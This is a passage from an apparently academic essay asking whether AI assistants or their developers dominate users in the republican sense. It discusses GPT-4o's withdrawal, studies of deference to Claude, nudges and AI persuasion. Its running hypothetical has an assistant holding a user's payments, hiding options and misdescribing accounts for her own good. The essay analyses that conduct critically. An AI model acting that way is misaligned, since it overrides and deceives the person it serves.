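- Technical limits. Nobody can fully explain why some AI systems produce the results they do, which makes it hard to hold anyone to account for them.
- Social structures. Existing institutions add to the developers' power and make it harder for other people to challenge what they decide.

The first of these is a power to interfere, while the other two mostly explain why nothing checks that power. The second also partly limits the developer's control, because a company that can't explain its assistant's behaviour can't fully direct it. When Ana's assistant holds a payment for reasons nobody can reconstruct, she can't contest the reasoning, and the developer may be as surprised as she is. This opacity makes the assistant a more plausible master in its own right.

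In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas places the power in the system, describing an arbitrary power relation between the AI and the person subject to it. But she traces the problem to ineffective regulation and an "innovation-friendly" approach, which are failures to restrain companies. Her dissertation therefore seems to locate the power better, at least for systems that their developers can still change at will. It also concludes that more explainable systems and voluntary public participation in their design won't remove the domination without changes to law and the economy.

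Hamilton likewise speaks of people who are subject to algorithms "and those who develop them". His main examples are advertising and social media, where the algorithms serve the company's interests and not the user's. In most of his examples, executives make the important decisions, as when Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg turned down proposals to limit the spread of inflammatory posts because he feared they would hurt the company's profits. In one example involving an assistant, Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot that would run for mayor, and OpenAI ended the bid by cutting off his access. Hamilton thinks the decision may have been reasonable, but points out that it let a private company remove a potential candidate from a ballot.

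### OpenAI and GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o shows how a developer can use this power over many users at once. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for most users until August 2025. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in its release notes that GPT-5 would replace GPT-4o and several other models when it launched, and that ChatGPT would automatically move old conversations to the closest GPT-5 equivalent. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the notes and observes that consumers got no transition period. In VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*, a spokesperson said the company made the change so that users would have one model for everything and would not have to pick one for each task.

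Many users protested, and the next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and "watch usage to determine how long to support it". On 12 August he announced that all paying users had it again, and promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew it.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth and conversational style. It also said that it had since improved the personality of newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI didn't specify in the announcement whether that figure includes free users, who had not regained access to the model. If it does, the share among people who could choose GPT-4o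 was higher.

Business customers could keep using GPT-4o in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. By then OpenAI had also retired GPT-5.1, one of the newer models whose improvements it had cited in January. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* gave users of the o3 model 90 days' notice and users of GPT-4.5 about 30.

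Few people would call a shop a master for discontinuing a product. Pettit's account of options helps explain when a withdrawal matters. He counts writing to a newspaper by letter or by email as one option if no difference between them matters to the writer or counts by convention as mattering. Someone who used ChatGPT to convert recipes may therefore have lost nothing when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, but someone who had spent a year writing a novel with GPT-4o, and found that its successor wrote differently, lost an option that mattered to her. It is less clear whether she also lost part of a basic liberty, since she could still write and publish the novel.

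The case is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI dominated its users in the choices republicans care about most. It is better evidence that the power was held by OpenAI rather than the assistant. GPT-4o played no part in the decisions to remove, restore and retire it. Users did influence OpenAI, which responded within a day. But the company remained free to decide how long to keep the model and how much notice was "plenty", so a republican would compare it to a master who listens to complaints.

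Users acting together may still have more power than this comparison suggests. Thomas Simpson calls people a "team" if they can act together without being organised as a group agent, such as citizens who protest in the streets against their government. ChatGPT's users acted somewhat like a team in August 2025. One novelist cancelling her subscription on her own would have had much less effect. But a team has power only while enough people care about the same thing.

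### Could the master be the system itself?

Some philosophers think that looking for an individual or corporate master leaves out part of the problem. Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan argue that laws, norms and customs can dominate people by giving them a lower standing than others. Gädeke accepts that individuals can dominate too, if such laws, norms and customs authorise their power, while Hasan denies that individuals as such ever do. A woman in a patriarchal society might avoid every relationship that would put a particular man in charge of her. On their view, she would still be dominated, because her society would still decide what women must do without giving her a voice.

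Nineteenth-century labour republicans made a related argument about work. A worker without land or tools has to take a job under some boss, though no particular boss has power over him until he is hired. He is not free to refuse them all, and no single employer is responsible for that.

Warehouse workers managed by algorithms are a modern example. An algorithm may cut a worker's hours because she missed a target it set, and her supervisor may have no power to restore them. On the structural view, she is subject to an arrangement of employment law, market pressure and workplace rules, and she still would be if she moved to a similar warehouse nearby.

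Republicans usually reply that agents dominate through systems, so institutions and ideologies are sources of a master's power but aren't masters themselves. Hasan calls this the "facilitation view". In the warehouse, the company installed the algorithm, benefits from it and could switch it off, so the worker has a master even if she never meets anyone who speaks for the company. Hasan objects that the facilitation view makes a slaveholder and a back-alley robber essentially alike, since both have unchecked power and differ only in where they got it.

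The reply works well for a single warehouse, but less well when people have no alternative to using an assistant. Suppose every bank and landlord in Ana's city required people to deal with them through an assistant. Each developer would have power over its own users, but no single developer would have made it impossible to live without an assistant. Pettit can still complain about this to the state, which could require banks to offer another way to pay. He can think that somebody should change the arrangement without calling it a master.

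### Possible masters

Ana may also have to deal with a business that deploys the assistant, as when her bank builds one on another company's model. Maas counts such businesses among the shapers. Together with the state, that makes four possible masters:

| Possible master | Power over Ana | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Holding a payment; keeping an invitation from her; misleading her about her options | A bank that refuses unauthorised holds; her own power to overrule it |
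| Developer | Retraining the assistant; rewriting its rules; withdrawing it; closing her account | Enforceable limits on changes; compulsory notice; a regulator; a rival she could move to at a bearable cost |
| Business deploying it | Choosing what the assistant may do with her accounts; adding its own instructions; making it the only way to reach the business | Consumer and banking law; a way to deal with the business without the assistant |
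| State | Ordering companies to block her payments; banning the assistant; running one itself | Courts; a constitution; control that she shares with other citizens |

The last row affects the others, because most checks on companies depend on a state that can enforce them. Hamilton doubts that national governments can enforce them well when developers operate across borders and release products faster than legislatures can respond. If Ana lives in a small country and her developer is based in a large one, her vote gives her little control over the company. Hamilton therefore wants supranational institutions that can hold developers to account.

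Two of these agents can dominate Ana at once if each can interfere at will without the other's permission. An employee can be in the power of both a branch manager, who can dismiss her today, and a head office, which can dismiss them both tomorrow. The assistant might hold Ana's payment tonight before anyone at the developer knows about it, and the developer might withdraw the assistant next week. The developer's ability to overrule the assistant frees Ana from the assistant's power only if the developer would have to use it when she asked.

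If the assistant only carried out its developer's instructions, the developer would be Ana's only master. The same would be true if engineers made a wayward assistant perfectly obedient to the developer. Ana would then have one fewer master, but the developer would have more power over her than before, because the assistant would do whatever the developer ordered.

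## Do people defer to or censor themselves before a powerful assistant?

If an assistant or its developer has a master's power over users, some users might choose their words carefully and agree more readily than they otherwise would, as people do around masters. Republicans have long treated such behaviour as a sign of domination. Researchers have some evidence of how people behave with chatbots, but most of it concerns systems with far less power than Ana's assistant.

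### The eyeball test

Pettit's eyeball test says that people are secure enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Faculty Book* gives a simpler version, in which a free person can do this "without fear of intimidation or rebuke". It leaves out "good reason", which Pettit needs so that timidity alone doesn't make anyone unfree. The reason must also come from the other person's power. A friend doesn't dominate someone who avoids her eye because he owes her an apology.

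Laborde (2024) says in *Being Free, Feeling Free* that failing the test may be a symptom of domination but isn't domination itself. So feelings are evidence of whether a relationship involves domination, but they can mislead.

Sparrow applies the eyeball test to a superintelligence. It probably wouldn't have eyes, and he doubts that looking into its security cameras would reassure anybody. People would have a strong incentive to pander to it, as cats and dogs please the people who feed them, and would find it hard to make plans while wondering how it might respond. Even if they felt no fear, they would know that they survived only because it let them.

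Luck extends his parallel with God to this test, which our relation to God would also fail. But he restates the test as whether two parties can treat each other as equals, which is easier to fail than Pettit's version. Ana can look her doctor in the eye despite knowing much less medicine. Greater intelligence alone wouldn't make a superintelligence fail Pettit's test, but unchecked power over us would, so the test only restates Sparrow's main argument.

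The test is awkward to apply to an idealised assistant like Ana's. She seems to have little reason to fear or defer to it, because flattery doesn't affect it and it stops only payments it predicts she will regret. But she has reason to be careful about what she tells it. If she mentions that she has slept badly and quarrelled with her sister, it may predict that she will regret buying a motorcycle that afternoon, and hold the deposit. So she might keep quiet about the quarrel, or describe the motorcycle as a way of getting to work. She would then be managing the assistant much as a slave manages a master's moods, even though it is benevolent and has no moods. She would have much less reason to do this with an adviser that could only comment on the purchase.

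### When fear is part of unfreedom

Laborde argues that fear can sometimes be more than a symptom. She considers young men from racial minorities in the United States and France who fear that the police will arbitrarily arrest or even kill them, and women in London who avoid jogging at dusk. The law formally protects both groups, and an attack on any particular evening is unlikely. She asks whether they are unfree because they feel unfree.

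Laborde's answer depends on how securely one person holds power over another. The law and other slaveholders would support a slaveholder whatever he decided to do to his slaves, so the slaves are unfree no matter how afraid they are or how likely a whipping is. A mugger in a well-policed city can't count on allies and should expect punishment, so he dominates nobody, even if he occasionally succeeds. Laborde calls the cases in between "contingent domination". For example, a violent police officer may escape punishment if his colleagues cover for him, but this depends on who is on duty and what they will tolerate.

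Laborde thinks probability matters in these intermediate cases, but nobody can measure it well from outside. The average citizen's risk is a poor guide to the risk faced by a young man from a particular neighbourhood, and researchers could define the group used to estimate his risk in countless ways. She therefore starts from what people at risk have learned from experience and from one another. One of her examples is "the talk", in which Black American parents teach their children how to survive an encounter with the police.

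Laborde argues that feeling unfree can be part of what makes someone unfree, but only if they sincerely believe they are dominated, their evidence supports that belief, and the evidence isn't false. She says this excludes men who believe that feminists dominate them.

Whether Ana's assistant dominates her wouldn't depend on her fearing it, but fear could make her situation worse. Laborde mentions a lodger at constant risk of eviction who doesn't make friends nearby because she keeps looking for somewhere else to live.

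Uncertainty about who might read a chatbot conversation is closer to the intermediate cases, because a user may have no way of finding out who could obtain it. But Laborde sets aside domination by companies, and her argument assumes prejudices that help wrongdoers find accomplices. It therefore applies best to users from groups that already have good evidence of mistreatment, and it doesn't show that everyone who feels uneasy about a chatbot is unfree.

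### Claude users who defer

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of deference to an assistant. Researchers at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto used language models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. They also rated "authority projection", in which a user treats the assistant as a superior or definitive authority, from none (the user treats it as a tool or a peer) to severe (the user explicitly submits to it).

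Severe authority projection was rare, occurring in about one conversation in 3,900, according to The Decoder. At that rate, a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day, the figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, would have about 26,000 such conversations daily. Some users called Claude "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions or told it that it knew better than they did.

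Many of the conversations that the classifier selected were less dramatic. Sharma and colleagues sorted 539 of them by the role the user gave the assistant. The most common was expert, mentor or adviser, for instance when someone wanted career advice. The second most common group was conversations the classifier had selected by mistake, in which the user was the superior and made the assistant use titles such as "Master". Owner or master came third, followed by spiritual authority and by parent or partner. The "Master" conversations included role play, and in some the word appeared only in computer code or in the assistant's replies. Fewer than 539 conversations therefore involved someone sincerely submitting to Claude.

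Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as harmful in itself, since treating a doctor as an authority is common and appropriate. But among conversations with at least moderate potential to mislead users or take over their decisions, those in which the user treated Claude as an authority more often showed signs that this had happened. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. The link between deference and harm is a correlation, and people in a crisis may be both more deferential and more likely to make decisions they regret. Anthropic describes Claude's influence in personal matters as helpful in the vast majority of cases, though it is judging its own product.

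Dependence may be better evidence of a master's power than the word "Master". The Decoder reports severe reliance in one conversation in 2,500. Some of these users consulted Claude before nearly everything they did, and the study gives the example of asking whether to shower or eat first. Users also worried about message limits and losing their conversations. The developer decides both, so someone who can't get through the day without Claude has reason to fear the developer's decisions, even if it is the assistant she obeys.

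The ratings are approximate. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a case it rated "severe" might be moderate by human standards. The study also covers only one week of one company's users, and each conversation was analyzed separately. The most important limit for the republican question is that the data include only what people typed, so anything a user was afraid to mention would be missing.

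### Confiding and holding back

Many people tell chatbots more than they tell other people. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), one student described telling ChatGPT about fears that would be hard to share even with a close friend. Another had noticed friends and relatives telling chatbots things they probably wouldn't say aloud. These are only two students' remarks, but they conflict with the idea that people are guarded with machines.

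People can also be comfortable being interviewed by a machine. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) knew that their interviewer was an AI, and on average found the conversation relaxed, pleasant and natural. They rated the interviewer above the midpoint of the scale for politeness, clarity, impartiality and compassion, with compassion somewhat lower than the rest. But the interviewer had no power over them, and they might have been less relaxed with one that could withhold their rent payment.

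*Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) describes people who confided in their AI partners about traumas and sexual matters but still feared that others would see the conversations. One participant worried about "being reported because I expressed some political dissatisfaction".

*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) found a similar mixture among women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. They shared more personal details than they would with other tools, partly because the chatbots seemed human and asked follow-up questions. Many didn't know what happened to their data or were wrong about it, so they may have been open out of ignorance as much as trust.

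Some of the women also feared surveillance and prosecution. The paper reports no known evidence that chatbots such as ChatGPT proactively watch for these conversations, but it notes that law enforcement can subpoena a company for user data and that the company must comply. The women's fear therefore has some basis, and it concerns the state at least as much as the assistant. If a company passed conversations to the police whenever it saw fit, it would have a further power over its users, because it would decide whom the police heard about.

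Anthropic's study shows how much a developer can learn from conversations without anyone reading them in the ordinary way. Its models classified and summarised the conversations using a tool designed to protect privacy, and the researchers say nobody viewed user data without permission. They also say Anthropic keeps conversations for a limited period, and for longer if users have rated them. These practices may give users good reason to be less afraid, but a republican would want to know whether anyone outside the company could stop it from changing them.

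An experiment with robots gives more direct evidence that people hold back. *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026) compared robots that disclosed different amounts to the people working with them. Participants disclosed less to the more talkative robot, which described past conversations that the researchers had made up. One participant felt that "it's just gonna share what I say to like another worker later on". The researchers suggest privacy concerns as one possible explanation. If they are right, people were guarding against colleagues who might hear what they said, not against the robot.

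Republican theorists made a similar argument about surveillance before chatbots became common. A 2017 article from IEET, a technology-ethics institute, describes the claim by two scholars, Hoye and Monaghan, that indiscriminate mass surveillance by the state is dominating because it demands "the universal ingratiation of citizens", who have to follow unwritten norms of fear and suspicion. This claim is about what surveillance requires of people and doesn't show how they actually respond. The comparison is also imperfect because chatbot users choose what to type, although they may have little choice if they need the assistant for something important.

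### Power or expertise?

People can change their behaviour to suit a machine without fearing it. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) ran an online experiment in which some workers knew an AI would judge their work and others expected human judges. Workers with an AI judge produced more, but the quality was lower once the researchers allowed for quantity. They were also more likely to use outside tools, including language models, though this didn't appear to explain the differences in their work.

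These workers may have guessed that a machine would reward quantity and adapted their work to suit the judge with power over them. They may also have cared less about a machine's opinion of their work. The experiment compares two kinds of judge, so it doesn't show how people behave when nobody is judging them.

Sharma and colleagues' example of a doctor shows why power and expertise are hard to separate. A doctor knows more than her patient and also controls his access to prescription drugs, so he may agree with her because he thinks she is right or because he wants the prescription. If he would take the same advice from a friend who had retired from medicine, he is probably deferring to expertise. Similarly, Ana might tell her assistant "you know better than me" out of deference to its expertise, when she buys the tyres it recommends because it knows more about tyres, or out of deference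 to its power, when she pretends to agree so that it will let a payment through.

An experiment could separate these motives by varying what an assistant knows and what it can do:

| | It cannot hold her payments | It can hold her payments |
|---|---|---|
| **It knows little about money** | Ana has no reason to defer to it. | She has reason to placate it, but not to believe it. |
| **It knows a lot about money** | She has reason to believe it, but not to placate it. | She has reason to do both, and an observer could easily mistake one for the other. |

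If people argued less with an assistant that could hold payments than with an equally knowledgeable one that couldn't, or told it less about themselves, that would be evidence of deference to power. The data from Claude don't allow this comparison, because the researchers only observed conversations and didn't vary the assistant's power. Role play and politeness also make the data harder to interpret.

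The experimenters would also have to watch what people did, because asking them about trust might not reveal much. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants could reconsider their own rankings after seeing an AI's. The share who reconsidered rose from 35.0% to 59.2% when the AI adapted what it said to their personal context. Participants who received the adapted responses didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy, likeable or competent than other participants did, but they reported feeling more influenced by it.

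## Are an assistant's nudges and defaults a form of domination?

Ana's assistant can change what she does with her money without holding back a payment. It can put one savings account at the top of a list, or fill in a form so that she only has to press "accept". Both are nudges, a term popularized by the economist Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who later proposed the Choice Engine, in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They call the setting in which people choose, including the order and wording of the options, "choice architecture". A nudge is any part of that setting that predictably changes what people do without ruling out an option or much altering their financial incentives. In one of their examples, a cafeteria manager puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake, and more customers take fruit, although the cake is still there at the same price.

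Thaler and Sunstein call their programme "libertarian paternalism". It is paternalist because it is meant to make people better off by their own standards, and libertarian because people can still choose something else. If freedom is non-interference, a nudge hardly affects it. Republicans also need to know whether the power to nudge is a power to interfere, and who controls that power.

### Which nudges interfere with a choice?

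On Pettit's account, an agent interferes by removing, replacing or misrepresenting an option, or by credibly threatening to. Some nudges do none of these things, while others come close:

- Changing a default. Employees who face a long list of retirement plans often never pick one, so some employers enrol everyone and let them opt out. Each employee has the same options as before. If opting out took ten phone calls, the employer would have replaced an easy option with a tiresome one.
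- Ordering options. Putting the fruit first removes nothing. But if Ana believes that her assistant lists savings accounts by interest rate, and it actually lists them by how hard it is to take the money out, the list misrepresents them.
- Framing. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 out of 100 people are alive five years after an operation, or that ten are dead. The first version makes patients more likely to agree. Both are true, but manipulation can be interference even without a lie, so this is a borderline case. The surgeon could avoid the problem by giving both figures.
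- Withholding an option. The assistant leaves the account with the best rate off its list because Ana would find it too easy to spend the money. She could still open that account, but if she takes the list to be complete, the assistant has misled her about her options.
- Misdescribing an option. The assistant tells Ana that an account charges for early withdrawals when it doesn't. This is interference, however much good the lie does her.

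Withholding an option may also be less serious than taking away one a person already has. In *Withdrawing Versus Withholding Freedoms*, the philosopher Andreas Schmidt accepts that withdrawing an option often interferes more with people's freedom than withholding it, though he thinks this gives smokers at best a very weak claim to keep cigarettes on sale. By that reasoning, it would usually be worse for the assistant to close an account Ana uses than to leave a similar one off its list.

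In a brief remark, Pettit approves of nudging as long as it isn't unduly manipulative or deceptive. But an assistant that has only ever set fair defaults may also be able to misdescribe an account, and its record doesn't show that anything would stop it.

### Nudges from a government and nudges from a company

Till Grüne-Yanoff argues that simply authorising a government to nudge makes its citizens less free, because it gives the government more arbitrary power. The reasoning behind this objection, as Schmidt (2017) sets it out in *The Power to Nudge*, is that people need to control any power over their lives, but they can't control nudges because nudges are by nature hard to see.

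Schmidt denies that nudges have to be hidden. One argument for hiding them is that they stop working once people know about them. But in an experiment he cites on advance directives, which record what medical care people would want if they could no longer decide, telling people about the default did not make it less effective. People may go along with a nudge because they see its point, as Schmidt did when he noticed that his employer had enrolled him in a pension. If openness does weaken some nudges, he thinks we should accept that.

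He also thinks people need not notice every nudge, as long as a "watchful person" could detect each one and understand its purpose with reasonable effort. We require no more of car safety rules or drug approvals, which also shape what we can buy in ways few of us keep track of.

Citizens must also have control over a government's nudges, because openness alone doesn't prevent domination. Schmidt relies on Pettit's model of democracy, in which citizens can influence and challenge policy through elections, courts, regulators and campaigning groups. This control need not be constant. A rider whose horse is already going the right way can leave the reins slack and still be in control, because she would pull on them if it turned. Schmidt concludes that a government's nudges don't dominate citizens who have this kind of control over them.

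Schmidt asks whether people control a power to *influence* their lives, which is broader than the power to *interfere* in their choices that Pettit uses to define domination. An honest default influences people without interfering, so on a strict reading of Pettit it couldn't dominate anyone even if nobody controlled it. Schmidt replies that systematic nudging can add up to significant control if it extends to more and more areas of life.

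The defence doesn't automatically cover a private assistant. Ana doesn't vote on her developer's defaults, and the developer doesn't have to explain them to her. Schmidt thinks private companies' nudges are typically an uncontrolled power, and wants governments to use nudges and regulation against them. For example, a government could require stricter default privacy settings, or put traffic-light labels on food whose packaging makes it look healthier than it is. He doubts customers can control companies' nudges by going elsewhere. A company that loses a customer rarely learns which nudge was to blame, and a nudge that works well brings in more business.

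But one of Schmidt's examples suits an assistant better than democratic control does. Someone who wants to eat less asks her partner to serve dinner on smaller plates, and she controls the nudge because she can withdraw the request. Ana could ask her assistant to encourage her to save and tell it to stop when she has had enough. She would control its nudges more directly than any citizen controls a government's, provided she could tell when it was nudging her.

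### Hypernudges

When nudges are personalized, it may be difficult to tell whether they are a form of domination. Yeung (2016), in *'Hypernudge'*, compares a speed hump with the directions in Google Maps. A speed hump treats every vehicle alike, including ambulances. Google Maps follows one driver, and if she ignores a suggested turning, it works out a new route from where she is. Such directions are a hypernudge, a nudge that software tailors to one person and continuously updates.

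Yeung, a legal scholar, describes three ways the software keeps updating. It responds to what the person does, sends data back to whoever designed the choice, and learns from trends among all its other users. The company can also reach all its users at once, whereas a speed hump affects a car or two at a time.

Suppose an assistant is trying to get Ana to save more. It learns that she ignores messages about money on Monday mornings but reads them on payday, and that she cares more about buying a flat than about retirement. If each message had an independent 10% chance of persuading her, the chance that at least one of 20 messages would succeed is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). A republican who examines each message separately may find no interference, because each is easy to refuse, even though the series will probably persuade her.

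The messages also make Schmidt's watchful person less useful. Citizens can compare the letters they get from a tax office, but no other user receives Ana's messages. She could learn that the assistant nudges her without recognising which message was a nudge.

Yeung's main targets are companies that nudge people for profit, so her worry about bad motives doesn't apply to Ana's idealised assistant, but her other objections do. She argues that nudges which exploit weaknesses in people's thinking are deceptive even when their purpose is legitimate, and that a general acceptance of terms and conditions doesn't authorise deception. Hardly anyone reads such terms, and she cites an estimate that reading every online privacy policy one encounters would take 244 hours a year.

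### Choice Engines and the opt-out

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) treats the philosophy of nudging as an early form of the temptation to let a technology rule us. Sunstein is more hopeful, and argues in *Liberal AI* (2026) that his Choice Engines could serve liberal goals. People often lack information and make predictable mistakes that leave their future selves worse off. Somebody might buy a cheap fridge and then pay higher electricity bills for 15 years. A Choice Engine could point this out and still let her buy the fridge. It could also adapt to each person, since people care about different things.

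Sunstein does not think this makes every Choice Engine safe. He had already warned in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) that self-interested actors could use them to exploit people's ignorance and biases. He also recognises that the engines could deceive or manipulate people, and he wants legal safeguards. According to The Regulatory Review's *Harnessing AI to Combat Climate Change*, he concedes that they remain somewhat paternalistic even though the consumer makes the final choice.

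The Cosmos Institute essay replies that the freedom to opt out isn't enough. It draws on John Stuart Mill's view that judgement, like a muscle, improves only with use. A woman who accepts a Choice Engine's advice about a car may get a better car, but she gets no practice in weighing trade-offs. After ten years of this she could still reject its advice, but she might no longer be able to tell when she should. The engine would also have determined which of her wishes counted as biases, so she might come to want whatever it recommended.

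As evidence, the essay cites a study in which school students using ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice assignments, but 17% lower on exams taken without it. The study shows that help can get in the way of learning, though learning a school subject may not be much like deciding how much to save. People have also long left pensions and car repairs to experts without losing their judgement about everything else.

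The essay's complaint is that users lose an ability, which isn't domination. A man who consulted a horoscope before every decision might lose his judgement too, without being in anybody's power. But the loss matters to republicans because an opt-out protects a user only if she can tell when to use it. As the essay points out, someone who has learned to defer to a good engine is badly placed to notice when it starts to exploit her. She would then depend more on the developer's goodwill, even though her legal right to opt out hadn't changed.

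### How persuasive is AI?

An assistant can also argue with its user. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested how good AI is at this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, released in June 2026 with a follow-up added in September. Their four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants which kind of persuader they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and most could win cash prizes of up to £1,000.

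| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

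In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers who had worked for a fundraising firm raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group's average, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation. But some decisions need only a moment's agreement, and an assistant could raise the subject again every week. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether repeated conversations make the effects last.

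### Persuasion, manipulation and the gifted persuader

An assistant that persuades Ana with accurate and relevant reasons doesn't interfere in her choice, however often it succeeds. But its persuasive skill does add to its power to interfere, because the same skill would help it mislead her. In experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and that participants' sense of having heard lies was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. An assistant with these abilities could misrepresent Ana's options with little risk that she would notice.

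Persuasion is harder to distinguish from manipulation than truth is from lies. A manipulator goes around a person's judgement instead of giving her reasons to weigh. Thaler and Sunstein reject subliminal advertising on roughly this ground. They would object even if a government announced that it was using it, because nobody could see the individual messages to monitor them. Secrecy is a useful warning sign, but an open nudge can bypass judgement too. For example, an employee may keep a default pension because she agrees with it, or only because she never gets round to changing it.

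The AI in the experiments made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, more than most people could assess in 14 minutes. Some participants may have been persuaded in the ordinary way, by one argument that mattered to them. Others may have taken the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, in which case the AI changed their views without their weighing much of what it said. The data don't show which happened more often.

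Even if being persuasive gives someone power to mislead, republicans can deny that every gifted persuader is a master. The same worry about finding domination too easily arises for the waiter who could poison a customer, and they can give the same answer, that checks limit the person's power. A charming car salesman could talk many people into a bad deal, but he may be liable for a lie under consumer law, he would lose sales if he got a bad reputation, and his customers can ask a friend or another dealer before they sign. A persuader without such checks, such as a guru whose followers no longer speak to anyone else, is a better candidate for a master.

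An assistant could be closer to the salesman or to the guru, depending on its circumstances. It may be the adviser Ana would have asked about the salesman. It talks to her in private, has information about her worries, and may fill in the form as soon as she agrees. If she also gets advice elsewhere and a regulator checks the assistant's claims, its skill gives it much less power over her. Limiting the length and speed of its messages might also help, though in the experiments an AI under these limits was still as persuasive as a well-prepared elite debater.

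### A savings default of 12 per cent

Suppose Ana earns £3,000 a month after tax. Left to herself she would save 5%, or £150. Her assistant predicts that she will be happier if she saves more, and moves 12% of her pay, £360, into a savings account each payday. That leaves her with £210 less to spend each month, or £2,520 a year. The assistant could do this in four ways:

| Version | What Ana knows and can do | Does it interfere? | Republican verdict |
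|---|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed and adjustable** | It tells her the rate and the reason before payday. She can change the rate at once. | No. Every rate is still open to her. | Not dominated in her choice of rate |
| **Hidden and adjustable** | She could change the rate in a menu, but it has never told her that there is a rate to change. | Yes, if its silence misleads her about her options. | Dominated while nothing forces it to tell her |
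| **Disclosed and fixed** | It tells her everything but will not change the rate. | Yes. It has removed the option of spending the £360. | Dominated, unless she controls the rule that fixes the rate |
| **Hidden and fixed** | She neither knows about the rate nor can change it. | Yes. It has removed an option and concealed the fact. | Dominated |

Only the adjustable versions are nudges in Thaler and Sunstein's sense, because a fixed rate leaves Ana no alternatives. Telling her about a fixed rate would be more honest than hiding it, and would improve her situation because she could complain or plan around it, but it wouldn't give her back the choice.

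People may disagree most about the hidden and adjustable version. A defender could say that Ana could find the transfers by checking her bank statement. But Schmidt also requires that people be able to discover a nudge's purpose, and the statement would show £360 leaving her account but not that the assistant had picked the amount or was counting on her not to look.

The assistant can't avoid the problem by having no default. If it moved nothing into savings until Ana asked, the rate would be zero, and she might keep that rate out of inertia too. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch point out that deliberately shaping a choice imposes one agent's will on another in a way that accidental influence doesn't. But once the assistant can predict the effect of a zero rate, leaving it at zero is also a decision. A republican can reasonably ask that Ana be able to see and change the default,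 but not that there be no default at all.

Even the disclosed and adjustable version leaves the developer with considerable influence. Suppose it raises the default from 12% to 15% for a million users with Ana's pay, tells them all, and lets anyone change it back. If 800,000 of them never get round to it, an extra £72 million goes into savings accounts every month. If we apply Pettit's definition to one user at a time, the developer has interfered with nobody. Under Schmidt's broader test, the developer's influence is a power that the users ought to control together, which they can't do by each changing their own settings.

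## Does the power to adjust, overrule or leave the assistant make the user free?

The developer of Ana's assistant could give her a menu for choosing which payments it may hold, a button for releasing a held payment at once, and a tool for moving to another company's assistant. A republican would still ask whether the developer could take these powers away, though many people would say that a user who can adjust, overrule and leave her assistant has nothing left to complain about.

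### Permission and control

Pettit compares people who have freedom of this kind to a horse whose rider gives it free rein. The horse has what Pettit calls latitude. It goes where it likes, but the rider can take up the reins again at any moment, as Shand (2014) points out in a review of Pettit's book *Just Freedom*.

Suppose Ana uses the menu to forbid all holds, and for a year every payment goes straight through. If the developer can delete the menu in its next update, she has been paying whom she likes with the developer's permission. Although the menu would look the same on her phone, she would have had control if her bank had to refuse any hold she hadn't authorised, because deleting the menu would then change nothing.

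Pettit says that someone has "standby" control over a choice if they leave it alone but could hinder it whenever they wanted. With a reliable release button, Ana has standby control over her assistant even if she never presses the button. But the developer also has standby control over Ana for as long as it can remove the button. An override can therefore end her domination by the assistant and still leave her exposed to the developer. The override also has to work in time, since a release that took until Monday would not help Ana pay rent due on Friday.

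### Layers of authority

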